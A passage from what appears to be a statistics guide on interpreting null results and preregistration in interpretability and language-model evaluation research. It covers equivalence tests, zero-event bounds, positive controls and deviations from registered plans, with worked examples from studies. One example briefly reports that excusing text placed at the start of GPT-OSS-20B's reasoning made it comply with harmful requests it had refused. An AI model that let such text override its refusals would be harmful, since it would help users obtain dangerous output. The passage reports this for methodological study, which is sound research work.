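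The procedure needs no correction for running two tests. The true effect cannot be both above 0.5 and below −0.5, so at most one of the two rejections can be wrong, and each test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

The 90% interval gives the same result without running the tests. Each one-sided test at the 5% level excludes 5% at one end, and the effects that neither test rejects form the 90% interval. For direction B, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.34, so the equivalence test succeeds only for margins above 0.34.

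The t-test again relies on normality, but the sign-flip test is an exact alternative. The team subtracts 0.5 from each of the five differences and tests whether the results are below zero, then adds 0.5 to each difference and tests whether the results are above zero. All five results are negative in the first case and positive in the second, so each one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Five models are therefore enough to show equivalence with an exact test at the 0.05 level, although they are too few to show a difference with an exact two-sided test. Four models are too few for either test, because their smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.0625.

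A narrow margin requires many more models. If direction B had no effect and its standard deviation were 0.25, the team would need about 15 models for an 80% chance of confirming that the effect is within 0.2 points. If the true effect were 0.1, the team would need about 40, because the upper half of the interval would have to fit between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Why observed power does not help

Researchers sometimes defend a null result by calculating power from the effect they observed. They argue that if the power was high, the test would have found a real effect, so there probably isn't one. For direction B, this calculation gives a power of about 10%.

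*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains why the argument fails. Observed power, like the "achieved power" in *ZAPS-DA*, is the p-value on another scale, so it is never high when the result is not significant. Treating high observed power as support for "no effect" also puts studies in the wrong order. A large study with p = 0.43 has an observed power of 12%, and one with p = 0.06 has 47%, but the second study's data fit "no effect" less well.

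The minimum detectable effect (MDE) avoids this circularity, but it describes the design and doesn't show which effects the data exclude. The interval shows that, and it can stop short of the MDE or extend past it. If a large study's estimate is exactly zero, its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, which is 59% of the MDE at 80% power. If the estimate falls just short of significance, the interval extends 3.6 standard errors from zero on that side, or 129% of the MDE. A null result from a study that could have detected an effect of 0.3 therefore doesn't by itself mean that the data exclude 0.3.

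In Nadaf's persona study, one experiment removed the persona subspace and compared two kinds of prompt. The difference between them was about −0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.334 to 0.139, and the MDE was 0.335. The interval barely excludes an effect as large as the MDE. If the estimate had been slightly further from zero, the result would still have been non-significant, but the interval would have included an effect that large.

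Both numbers are based on 195 prompts as the units, rather than the 75 clusters of paraphrases they form. If the prompts in each cluster added no information beyond the first, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, running from roughly −0.48 to 0.28. A band of a third of a standard deviation on each side of zero would just about contain the published interval, but not the wider one. Whether this null result is informative therefore depends on how similar the paraphrases are, as well as on the width of the band.

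### A margin fixed in advance

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested an effect against a margin chosen before any pilot data existed. It studies model training, but with five seeds, which is typical of a small interpretability experiment.

Developers often train code-writing models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, but some wrong programs pass weak tests. To find out whether weak tests make a model worse at new tasks, Zhang trained one model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred stricter tests per task, using the same five seeds for both. This question calls for a *non-inferiority test*, which is one half of an equivalence test. It has to rule out a loss larger than the margin, but a gain of any size is acceptable.

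The registered margin was 1.5 percentage points. The models trained on strict tests solved 0.20 points more of the new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74 and a one-sided upper bound of 0.75. Five other methods gave upper bounds of at most 1.07, also below the margin. Zhang calls the result a bounded effect and rejects the label "equivalence at zero". With five seeds, the design could not reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

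Training improved both versions by about two points on average across the same new tasks, so a loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled roughly three quarters of the benefit. Registering a margin in advance prevents a team from adjusting it to the data, but doesn't ensure that the margin is small enough. The observed bound of 0.75 is more reassuring than the verdict, but still allows a loss of more than a third of the benefit.

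The bound also applies only to the average over all the new tasks. On 47 tasks whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the strictly trained models scored 1.60 points higher, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.82. Zhang labels this analysis exploratory. The interval includes zero when the five most influential tasks are left out, and the pattern did not replicate cleanly in two other model families. The difference may be due to chance, but the bound does not rule out a real effect on these tasks, because a small average effect can include a larger effect on a minority of tasks.

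### A margin taken from the data

Many studies have no registered margin and instead report the smallest one their data would support. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined what happens when a research pipeline switches to a newer version of the language model that scores its proposals. In two model families, the old and new versions differed by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) on a set of test proposals. They gave both versions the same background facts to test whether differences in background knowledge explained the gap. This narrowed the gap by 0.060 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. They report that equivalence testing "excludes effects of 0.143 SD or larger".

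The margin of 0.143 is the far end of the 90% interval, so the equivalence test is guaranteed to succeed. Every dataset passes an equivalence test for some margin, so a researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always claim equivalence. For direction B, the researcher could claim that the effect is equivalent to zero within 0.34 points.

The objection is correct about the word "equivalent", but the upper limit of 0.143 is still valid. An upper confidence limit has the same error rate whether or not the researcher named a margin beforehand, provided that they fixed the method for calculating the limit in advance. The result is an *exclusion bound*, meaning that effects beyond 0.143 are incompatible with the data at the stated error rate. To conclude that the effect is too small to matter, the researcher would also have to argue that an effect of 0.143 would not matter.

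In the judge study, the bound of 0.143 supports the paper's main point, that missing facts do not explain the whole gap of 0.3. But missing facts could still explain nearly half of the gap, so the data do not show that their contribution is negligible.

It is easy to argue from a null result that there is no meaningful effect when the bound on the effect's size is very tight. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can report changes to their own computation. The experiment alters something inside the model, such as an attention head or an autoencoder feature, and asks the model whether anything changed. In matched *sham* runs, the model gets the same question with nothing altered. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a model reports a change more strongly in an intervention run than in a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5,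 and so does answering yes every time.

Over 11,216 pairs of runs from eight models, the AUROC was about 0.5007. Ferrara reports the tightest margin the data support, an advantage of less than 0.15 percentage points over guessing. Nobody would rely on a monitor with an AUROC of 0.5015, so this bound is far below any plausible smallest effect of interest, regardless of how the margin was chosen.

The bound applies to the average across these eight models. If all eight contributed equally and seven were guessing, the eighth could have an advantage of slightly over one percentage point and the average would still fall within the bound. For a claim about open-weight models in general, the sample size is eight.

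### When nothing happens in any trial

Some null results are counts of zero. In one set of refusal experiments, Reblitz-Richardson gave the open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B harmful requests that it normally refuses, and began its reasoning with text that excused the request. The model complied in none of seven cases, while text that cast suspicion on harmless requests made it refuse all seven of those. Deliberation appeared to push the model only towards refusing.

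The bootstrap gave this asymmetry an interval of zero width, because every sample drawn from seven zeros is seven more zeros. An exact bound starts from the opposite end, by looking for the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no successes. If each trial succeeds with probability q, all n trials fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the one-sided 95% upper bound,

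q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For seven trials the bound is 0.35, so the true compliance rate could have been as high as about one in three. Reblitz-Richardson used the *rule of three*, which approximates the bound as 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and which gives 0.43 here. The approximation is always too high, and the error is noticeable below about 20 trials.

| Trials without a success | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact two-sided 95% bound |
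|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.036 |

The two-sided bound is the upper end of a 95% interval, which allows only 2.5% error at that end. Papers use both one-sided and two-sided bounds, so they should state which one they report. For some tasks in the reward study, none of the four samples that passed the original tests were wrong programs. The paper gives a two-sided upper bound of 0.60 for the true share of wrong programs among passing samples, while the one-sided bound is 0.53.

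A team needs 29 trials without a success to show that a rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

When Reblitz-Richardson later tried a series of increasingly strong excusing texts, the strongest made the model comply with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing, and with 5 of the same 10 when the test was repeated. The first result was compatible with a rate of up to 35%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and the first text was probably too weak. A bound from zero events applies only to the intervention tested, so the first result did not support the conclusion about deliberation in general.

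Counting events is also safer than averaging when an effect is rare but large. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at random during training and measured whether their arithmetic improved anyway. At one checkpoint of the open language model OLMo-2, four of eight runs jumped from 13.5% accuracy to between 59% and 77.5%. At a much earlier checkpoint, eight runs gained an average of 0.5 points, which they classify as approximately zero. A t-interval around those eight small gains would be narrow, but it relies on future runs resembling these. With no jumps in eight runs, the upper bound on the probability of a jump is still 31%. Even at the later checkpoint, if half of all runs jump, a team that trained only four models would see no jumps about 6% of the time.

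### Tests that small samples help to pass

In an equivalence test, too little data leaves the question undecided. In some interpretability tests, by contrast, an explanation passes if the test fails to reject it, so a smaller sample makes a pass more likely.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes several tests for circuits, including an equivalence test. If a circuit carries out a task, it should do the task about as well as the whole model. The test compares their scores on each input and counts how often the circuit does better. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of the circuit doing better is between 0.4 and 0.6, and rejecting it means that the circuit is not equivalent to the model. A circuit therefore passes when the null hypothesis is not rejected, whereas Schuirmann's procedure would require rejecting the hypothesis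 of a difference.

The p-value floor shows how few inputs would make failure impossible. The worst possible circuit loses to the model on all n inputs, and the test then gives

p = 0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ,

the probability of an equally lopsided result at the edge of the null hypothesis. For six inputs this is 0.051, so at the 0.05 level every circuit passes with six inputs or fewer. One of the tasks in the paper, reversing a sequence of three symbols, has exactly six possible inputs. The model for that task is synthetic and its circuit is known to be correct. Shi and colleagues note that the test cannot really be applied there, because circuit and model score identically on every input.

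All four circuits that researchers had found in trained models failed the test, even with small samples. They did better than the full model on only 3%, 7%, 10% and 24% of inputs. Only the passes need further checking, because a rejection is as trustworthy here as in any other test.

The same paper's independence test did produce a null result. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing it should leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are independent, and again a circuit passes if the test does not reject this hypothesis. The circuit for *induction*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passed with p = 0.669 on 40 text sequences, and its measured dependence was 0.001. Two other circuits had the same measured dependence to three decimal places but failed with p = 0.01.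 The measure depends on how the scores are spread, so the values are not strictly comparable. But without an interval for the dependence, or a value that would count as negligible, we cannot tell whether the induction result is an informative null.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that for these two tests the desired outcome is to retain the null hypothesis, and that they did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. They word their conclusions carefully, claiming "non-equivalence" after a rejection and making no formal claim after a pass. The reversed logic is still easy to lose track of, since a tick in their results table means a rejected null hypothesis according to the caption but a pass according to the text.

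Their better safeguard is a pair of additional tests in which rejecting the null hypothesis favours the circuit. In the *sufficiency test*, for example, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits at matching the full model's behaviour. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to pass. With fewer than 29, it could not pass even by beating them all, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Using too few random circuits therefore makes the test inconclusive instead of favouring the circuit.

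The equivalence test could take the same form. The researcher would start from the hypothesis that the circuit's chance of beating the model is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and would claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval fell inside that range. For a circuit that truly wins half the time, about 215 inputs would give 80% power. The test would still ignore the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, even though it would be an excellent description of the model for most purposes.

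### A null result needs a working instrument

These calculations assume that the measurement would register an effect if there were one. A measurement that always returns the same number also produces a very narrow interval around zero. Researchers can test this assumption with a *positive control*, a case where they know the effect exists.

As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report interventions and ran it through the same procedure as the other models. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham runs, on directions it had not seen in training. This rules out a broken pipeline, but it doesn't show that the pipeline could detect a slight ability, because the control performed perfectly. A control with an AUROC of 0.55 would have been a more demanding check.

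There might also have been nothing inside the models to report. To check, Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations of two models. The probes distinguished interventions from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and none of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well. The activations contained the information, so its absence from the answers is evidence about the models' reporting.

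Those answers were a limited measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5, with no variation, whatever was happening inside it. Models like this one help make the pooled bound so tight. The same model's confidence in its answers did distinguish interventions from sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. The null result is therefore sound for what models say when asked directly, but it does not extend to all of their output.

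A positive control can also show that a null result is uninformative. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction that controls refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies within a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content. The score was the share of a direction that falls inside the subspace, and a low score would suggest that refusal is separate from morality. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson scored known moral directions, each against a subspace built from the others, and got values between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations was 0.557, so even the known moral directions did not score above chance.

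The reason was that the activations were measured at the last token before the model's answer, where they vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, although each activation vector has thousands of entries. A random direction in a space this small overlaps with any three of its dimensions by about √(3/15), or 0.45. A low score for the refusal direction at this position could not have been evidence of anything, and using more prompts would only have made the score more precise.

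*Saturation* is a different fault, in which the outcome is already as high or as low as it can go. When Reblitz-Richardson patched harmful content into prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, with a median change of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The patch worked, since it consistently shifted the model's moral judgements. But the model already refused these prompts 83% to 100% of the time, so more harmful content could hardly raise the score.

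This also explains the interval from −2.3 to 4.9 in the previous section, which is for the difference between two shares of the full patch's effect. Shares normally lie between 0 and 1, so their difference normally lies between −1 and 1, and the interval covers that whole range. Narrowing it to 0.3 on either side of its center would take more than a hundred times as many prompts, even if its width were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The width would not shrink that reliably, because calculating the shares means dividing by the full patch's effect on refusal, which was close to zero, and this makes them unstable. Reblitz-Richardson instead tested the opposite intervention, removing harmful content, which left the refusal score room to fall.

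That intervention consistently lowered refusal, by 0.11 to 0.20, when applied at layers 8, 12 and 14, but changed it by only 0.014 at layer 16. Earlier layers had apparently already determined the model's answer. A researcher who had patched only layer 16 would have found no effect at that layer and could easily have reported that the intervention had no effect on the model.

The reward study has a floor effect rather than a ceiling effect. On the 20 new tasks whose original tests were the most unreliable, weak and strict tests led to exactly the same performance. Zhang does not count this as evidence that weak tests are harmless, because the untrained model had never solved 17 of the 20 tasks, so performance could hardly have fallen.

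Researchers can sometimes build a positive control by planting the effect they are looking for. One theory of why narrow training spreads to unrelated behaviour predicts that the model's loss barely changes along some persona direction, so training can easily move the model along it. Nadaf estimated how the loss grows with distance along each direction. An exponent of 2 means the loss curves normally, and a higher exponent means the direction is unusually flat. The estimate for the persona directions was 2.001, almost the same as for random directions. On an artificial loss built with an exponent of 4, the same procedure returned 4.00. If it had returned 2 there as well, the measurements on the model would not have been evidence against a flat direction, however closely they agreed.

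## What does preregistration change?

A p-value compares the observed result with the results that the same procedure would have produced if the null hypothesis were true, and the procedure includes whatever the team would have done with different data. Suppose direction A raises the score in all five models at layer 12, but the team would have reported layer 14 if layer 12 had not shown this. The chance of a unanimous result at one layer or the other is higher than the 1/32 chance at layer 12 alone, although the five numbers are the same. A *preregistration* is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis that the team makes before seeing the data. Readers can use it to see what the procedure was.

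### What the record fixes

For the experiment with direction A, a useful record would settle eight choices.

| Choice | Possible entry | What can happen if the data decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | A raises the score more than a random direction | five falls also become a discovery, which doubles the false-positive rate |
| Unit of analysis | the trained model | 1,000 prompt-level differences stand in for five models |
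| Number of units | five | the team reports the subset of models that agree |
| Layer and readout | layer 12, average flattery rating | the team reports the best of many combinations |
| Exclusions | only runs whose training loss diverged | models that disagree turn out to have faults |
| Test | one-sided sign test | direction A has p = 0.0009 or 0.0625, depending on the test |
| Margin | 0.5 points | direction B is equivalent to zero for 0.5 but not for 0.2 |
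| Stopping rule | train five models, test once | the team trains more models until p falls below 0.05 |

The choice of layer and readout often leaves the team the most freedom. Suppose the team records two scores at each of five layers, which makes ten readouts, and has not said in advance which one matters. Under the null hypothesis, any one readout rises in all five models with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If the ten readouts are independent, the probability that at least one rises in all five models, as predicted, is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%. If the team would also have accepted a fall in all five, the probability is about 48%.

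Real readouts are rarely independent, and neighbouring layers tend to agree, so the true false-positive rate usually lies between 3% and 27%. The team has the same problem if it plots ten curves and tests only the most promising one.

A Bonferroni correction for ten readouts would lower the threshold to 0.005, which a one-sided sign test can reach only with at least eight models. Naming one primary readout in advance keeps the threshold at 0.05, which the test can reach with five.

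Exclusions have a similar effect. Suppose the team trains six models and, if one model's score falls, looks for a problem with its training run that would justify dropping it. A thorough search will often find one. If it always does, the team will report a one-sided p of 0.031 or less whenever at most one of the six scores falls, which happens by chance in 7 of 64 cases, or 11%.

### Training more models until the result is significant

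If the score rises in four models out of five, the team may train a sixth, then a seventh, and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05. Testing again after each new model raises the chance of a false positive. With a one-sided sign test, the p-value can first fall below 0.05 at five models, if the score rises in all five. It can also do so at eight models with one fall, at 11 with two and at 13 with three.

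The chance of at least one false positive is 3.1% after five models, 5.1% after eight, 7.9% after 13 and 9.9% after 20. If the team sets no maximum, it is certain to reach significance eventually, even if direction A does nothing.

Repeated testing raises the sign test's false-positive rate only modestly because the test has so few attainable p-values. For a normally distributed average with a known standard deviation, testing at the two-sided 0.05 level at five evenly spaced points raises the false-positive rate to 14%. A registered stopping rule can be as simple as "train eight models and test once". Sequential methods, described in the next section, allow early tests while controlling the error rate, and Asiaee proposes one for interpretability.

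### Five models are still five models

A team that preregisters the direction of an effect can defend a one-sided test. If all five models in an experiment show the predicted increase, that test gives a p-value of 0.031, whereas a two-sided test can't give less than 0.0625. Preregistration adds no units, so it doesn't raise the power of a given test or lower its smallest attainable p-value.

A one-sided test is legitimate if the hypothesis implied the direction of the effect before the data existed and the team would treat a fall in the score the same as no effect. A team that wants a tool for raising the flattery score meets both conditions, since it would discard one that lowered the score as readily as one that did nothing. If the team would announce a discovery when all five scores fell, its procedure is really two-sided, whatever it preregistered. The predicted direction also can't come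 from a pilot on the same five models, because that would count the same evidence twice.

By preregistering a one-sided test, the team gives up the ability to test for an effect in the opposite direction. If the team predicts a rise and all five models show a fall, the p-value is 1, and the team can present the falls only as a new hypothesis to test on other models. Surprises do happen, as in Nadaf's comparison of insecure code with teaching material.

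With six models, a two-sided test has the same smallest attainable p-value, 0.031, as a one-sided test with five, and it can still detect an effect in the opposite direction. This takes one more training run and lowers power slightly, from 59% to 53% if direction A works in 90% of models.

### A rule that no data could satisfy

Even a careful preregistration can contain a rule that is impossible to meet. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) registered such a rule. The paper is an evaluation of language models, not an interpretability study, but like many interpretability experiments it compares a few units under two conditions.

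A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but it gives variables generic names such as param_1 because it cannot restore the originals. A language model can replace these with descriptive names. Asjad tested whether the model derives those names from the code or reuses names memorized from similar programs. The model processed each function twice, once as the decompiler wrote it and once after Asjad had scrambled the generic names so that nobody could follow a value from one line to the next. If the model relied on those connections, scrambling should have made its names worse. The score measured how similar the model's names were to the originals. The useful range, from chance to an acceptable synonym, was only about 0.17 to 0.20 wide.

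The plan called for a signed-rank test on five functions and a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value this test can give with five pairs is 0.0625, so even a perfectly consistent effect would have failed. Asjad calls this "a defect in our pre-registration" and records the hypothesis as undecided. Asjad then registered two extensions, first to 12 functions and then to all 45 available, of which 25 were textbook examples and 20 were written by Asjad after committing the plan. A later table adds the power figures missing from the plan.

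| Functions per set | Smallest attainable p | MDE, textbook functions | MDE, new functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (registered) | 0.0625 | 0.101 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| 25 and 20 (all) | below 0.00001 | 0.071 | 0.047 |

The last row uses the variation that Asjad observed in the full sets, and the other rows are projections from the first five functions. The MDEs in the first row do not apply to the registered test, which had no power, because they come from a large-sample formula that ignores the smallest attainable p-value. Even for a t-test, the exact values would be about 0.13 and 0.06. The projections for 12 functions were also optimistic, because the added functions varied more than the first five. The realised MDEs were 0.133 and 0.039.

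The decompiler's generic names contain a prefix that indicates a variable's type or where the program stores it. With 12 functions in each set, removing the prefixes seemed to make the model's names worse, but neither effect stayed significant at the 0.05 level when more functions were added. For the textbook functions, the difference was 0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 functions and −0.005 (p = 0.65) with all 25, so the 13 added functions had a mean difference of about −0.06, as large as the original effect but in the opposite direction. For the new functions, the difference fell from 0.031 (p = 0.034) to 0.019 (p = 0.12), so the eight added functions averaged almost zero.

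Neither comparison was registered as primary, and neither p-value would have passed a correction for the study's six comparisons. A paper that stopped at 12 functions could still have reported both. Asjad committed, when registering the final extension, to report a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one.

With only five functions, the bootstrap intervals for the prefix effect had excluded zero in both sets. Five functions could therefore have satisfied a rule based on those intervals, but only because such a rule allows too many false positives. If all five differences have the same sign, the mean of every resample has that sign too, so a percentile bootstrap interval always excludes zero. The false-positive rate is therefore at least 6.25%.

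In another comparison, Asjad found that the model improved the names of textbook functions by 0.144 and those of new functions by 0.077. The two registered rank tests gave p-values of about 0.08, while a bootstrap interval for the gap excluded zero, running from 0.007 to 0.129. Asjad kept the registered tests and called the result undecided, because switching to the bootstrap would have meant choosing the test after seeing the outcome.

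### Checking a rule before registering it

A team can catch a rule that no result could satisfy by comparing the smallest attainable p-value with the significance threshold, after any correction for multiple testing. The next table shows this comparison for sign tests with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level.

| Planned tests | Corrected threshold | Pairs needed, one-sided | Pairs needed, two-sided | Two-sided, with one dissenter |
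|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Asjad advises replications to use at least six functions per set. With a correction for all six comparisons, they would need at least eight.

The preregistered count of pairs should be the number the team expects to have left after ties and exclusions. The wording of the significance rule can also matter. A direction that beats all 19 random controls has a p-value of exactly 0.05, the smallest that 19 controls allow, so the test can satisfy "at most 0.05" but never "below 0.05". A one-sided test comparing two groups of three models has the same minimum.

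The team can also run its finished analysis code on artificial data before registering it. If every artificial unit shows a huge effect in the predicted direction and the code still doesn't reject the null hypothesis, no real data will lead it to reject. This check would have shown within minutes that Asjad's rule could never reject the null.

The measurement tool also needs testing before it is registered. Asjad registered an automatic checker to measure whether the model's rewritten code still did the same thing, and a requirement that the checker be informative for at least 20% of function pairs. It was informative for 9.2%, which made three of the study's six hypotheses untestable. Asjad found that switching off one of the checker's settings raised the figure to 19.3%, one pair short of the requirement, and kept the original verdict. Trying the checker on one heavily optimised function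 beforehand would have revealed the fault. The data refuted one of the other three hypotheses and left two undecided.

A registered question can also be the wrong one. In the first version of the scrambling experiment, Asjad's program renamed each variable consistently, which left intact the connections that let the model follow every value through the code. A complete draft still reported the result as evidence about those connections. Outside readers caught the mistake. Asjad points out that neither the registration nor a faithful rerun could have revealed it, because both would have kept the same wrong comparison.

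### Registration in interpretability research

The strongest designs are possible when networks take little compute to train. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from a hypothesized mechanism, registers it, and only then generates test data from models that were not used to form the hypothesis. In the second stage, the researcher alters the mechanism directly, using controls and several intervention strengths. In the third, the researcher tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

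Bugaud applied this to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to test a claim about internal dimensions that do not respond to the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the true cases. In the third stage, the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the scale. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate is probably below 1.9%.

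Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Reporting the failures lets readers judge the two that passed. If a useless hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing, at least two of 15 independent ones would pass by luck 17% of the time, so passing is only moderate evidence. The accuracy on 300 new networks is much stronger evidence, more because of the number of networks than because of the registration. Bugaud derives sample-size guidelines for each stage from power analysis, but a design needs the same number of units whether or not a team can obtain them.

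In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) asks whether language models compute intermediate values, such as a + b when calculating a + b − c, or only carry copies of the inputs. An appendix lists every analysis with its outcome and status.

| Status | What Shalev Merin had settled, and when |
|---|---|
| Preregistered | thresholds and labels, frozen in the version history before the run |
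| Post hoc, rule before running | how to read the result, written down before seeing it, for an analysis conceived later |
| Exploratory | a decision rule in the code before the data, but no frozen registration |
| Pilot | no decision rule; the run served to choose a design |

Some analyses are labeled "post hoc, no rule". The table shows why a single label for a whole paper would mislead. The first study of intermediate values scored 0.118, narrowly missing its registered threshold of 0.15. The second was also preregistered, but Shalev Merin set its threshold, 0.025, after that miss. Its word problems passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one. The table includes this history so that readers can give the second result less weight than its registration alone would suggest.

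The registered rules sometimes produced verdicts that Shalev Merin would have preferred to avoid. In 1 of 270 artificial datasets, one with an extremely faint signal, a test responded to a value that was not there. A minimum signal strength would have excluded that case, but none was registered, so the verdict is that the test is not specific. In another analysis, the verdict under the registered rule was that the model did not use the intermediate value. The rule relied on a comparison that later proved weak, and a comparison with random interventions left the question open. Shalev Merin reports both readings and marks the second as post hoc.

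Reblitz-Richardson treats the registration of the refusal programme as a document with dated amendments and publishes them. They include the conclusions that changed as the experiment grew from 11 to 23 to 42 pairs of prompts. Another amendment changed a check on whether the contributions of a model's components add up to the total they are supposed to explain. The original rule was one-sided, requiring only a sum of at least 90%, so it could not detect an unexpectedly high sum, and one model passed with 305%. The amended rule requires a sum between 90% and 110%, and after a correction to the calculation the model's sum was 99.99%.

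Another amendment withdrew a claim based on three models. The two models whose refusals depended mainly on harm could still reverse their decision late, while the third settled on its decision early. But the models also differed in size, family and training, so three cases were too few to identify the cause. Reblitz-Richardson now presents the idea as a hypothesis for later work.

These amendments show how conclusions changed, but not how often a wrong conclusion went uncorrected. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the list contains only the failures that somebody caught. One error was published in an earlier paper, which reported a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between early and late layers. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the difference to about twofold. The error was found when the results were reread after publication.

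### Do permitted deviations defeat the purpose?

Supporters of preregistration, including Lakens, argue that it lets others judge how *severe* a test was. They follow the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who says a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. With five models, a false hypothesis passes 3% of the time if one readout is registered and 27% of the time if researchers can choose freely among ten independent readouts, so the same five rises come from a much less severe test when the choice is free.

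Rubin (2025) makes two objections in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*. The first is that the argument depends on Mayo's definition of severity. Karl Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than on background knowledge alone. If direction A is certain to raise the score and background knowledge makes a rise or a fall equally likely in each model, five rises are 32 times more probable under the hypothesis. The nine other readouts the team examined do not affect this ratio. Rubin concludes that preregistration cannot help anyone evaluate severity in Popper's sense, which relies on other scientists' criticism of the theory.

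The point about Popper is fair, but it does little to help a team that reports a p-value, because the p-value describes a procedure that includes the nine other readouts.

Rubin's second objection applies even on Mayo's definition. Advocates call a registration "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers depart from it when the data show it was unsuitable. But an error rate describes many imagined repetitions of the procedure, and in some of them the data would have prompted other departures. Nobody knows which departures or how many, so the false-positive rate rises by an unknown amount. According to Rubin, readers can then judge severity no better than if the team had registered nothing.

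The objection to departing from a preregistered plan is strong when the departure depends on how the result looks, as when a team replaces a readout because it showed no effect. But some departures are harmless. If rises and falls of equal size are equally likely under the null hypothesis, the sizes of the differences contain no information about their signs. A team that looks only at the sizes can therefore exclude an extreme model or drop a readout that never changes without affecting the error rate of a sign-flip test on the remaining data. This works only if the person making these decisions cannot see the signs, so a colleague can first remove them from the data file.

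For other departures, the team can report the registered analysis next to the revised one, as Asjad did at each sample size. If the team runs the registered test as planned, the test keeps its stated error rate whatever the team does afterwards. Rubin's argument is then a reason to distrust the revised p-value, but readers still have the registered one. This reply fails when the registered analysis cannot be run or has no power, as with Asjad's five functions.

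Supporters also recommend writing the plan as code that runs automatically on the data, which leaves less room for interpretation. But the code can contradict the plan. In one of Shalev Merin's preregistered studies, the frozen program required 90% accuracy where the registration specified 50%. Shalev Merin corrected the program after the first run and recorded the change.

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans and don't always mention it. Peter Clayson and colleagues surveyed registered studies that measure the brain's electrical activity, according to The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*. Of 385 registrations, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers (16%) followed their plans completely. They compared each paper with its registration on eight points, including sample size, exclusions and statistical method, and on average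 60% of the registered details matched.

Clayson attributes this mainly to researchers being short of time and not reporting small changes, rather than to dishonesty, and says the effect of many such changes on the results is unknown. The survey therefore doesn't show that 84% of the papers reached unreliable conclusions. It does show that readers learn little from the word "preregistered" on the first page until someone compares the paper with the plan. How well interpretability researchers follow their plans may differ, since a script can carry out more of the experiment, but this survey can't show whether it does.

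### Experiments that cost less than their registration

A clinical trial takes years, so nobody can run it in secret and register it afterwards. All the language model calls in Asjad's study cost $6.06, and extending the main comparison to every function cost $1.04. A researcher could run an experiment like this in an afternoon, keep the hypotheses that worked and register them the next morning. The timestamp would prove when the record existed, but not that the data were collected afterwards.

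The best protection is to test on something nobody could have had at the time of registration. For new training runs, a team can register a formula that computes the seeds from a public random number due to appear the following week. The team can't have tried those seeds before registering, though it may have tried others privately. There is no comparable guarantee for a fixed set of prompts or an existing model, so readers have to rely on the team's word.

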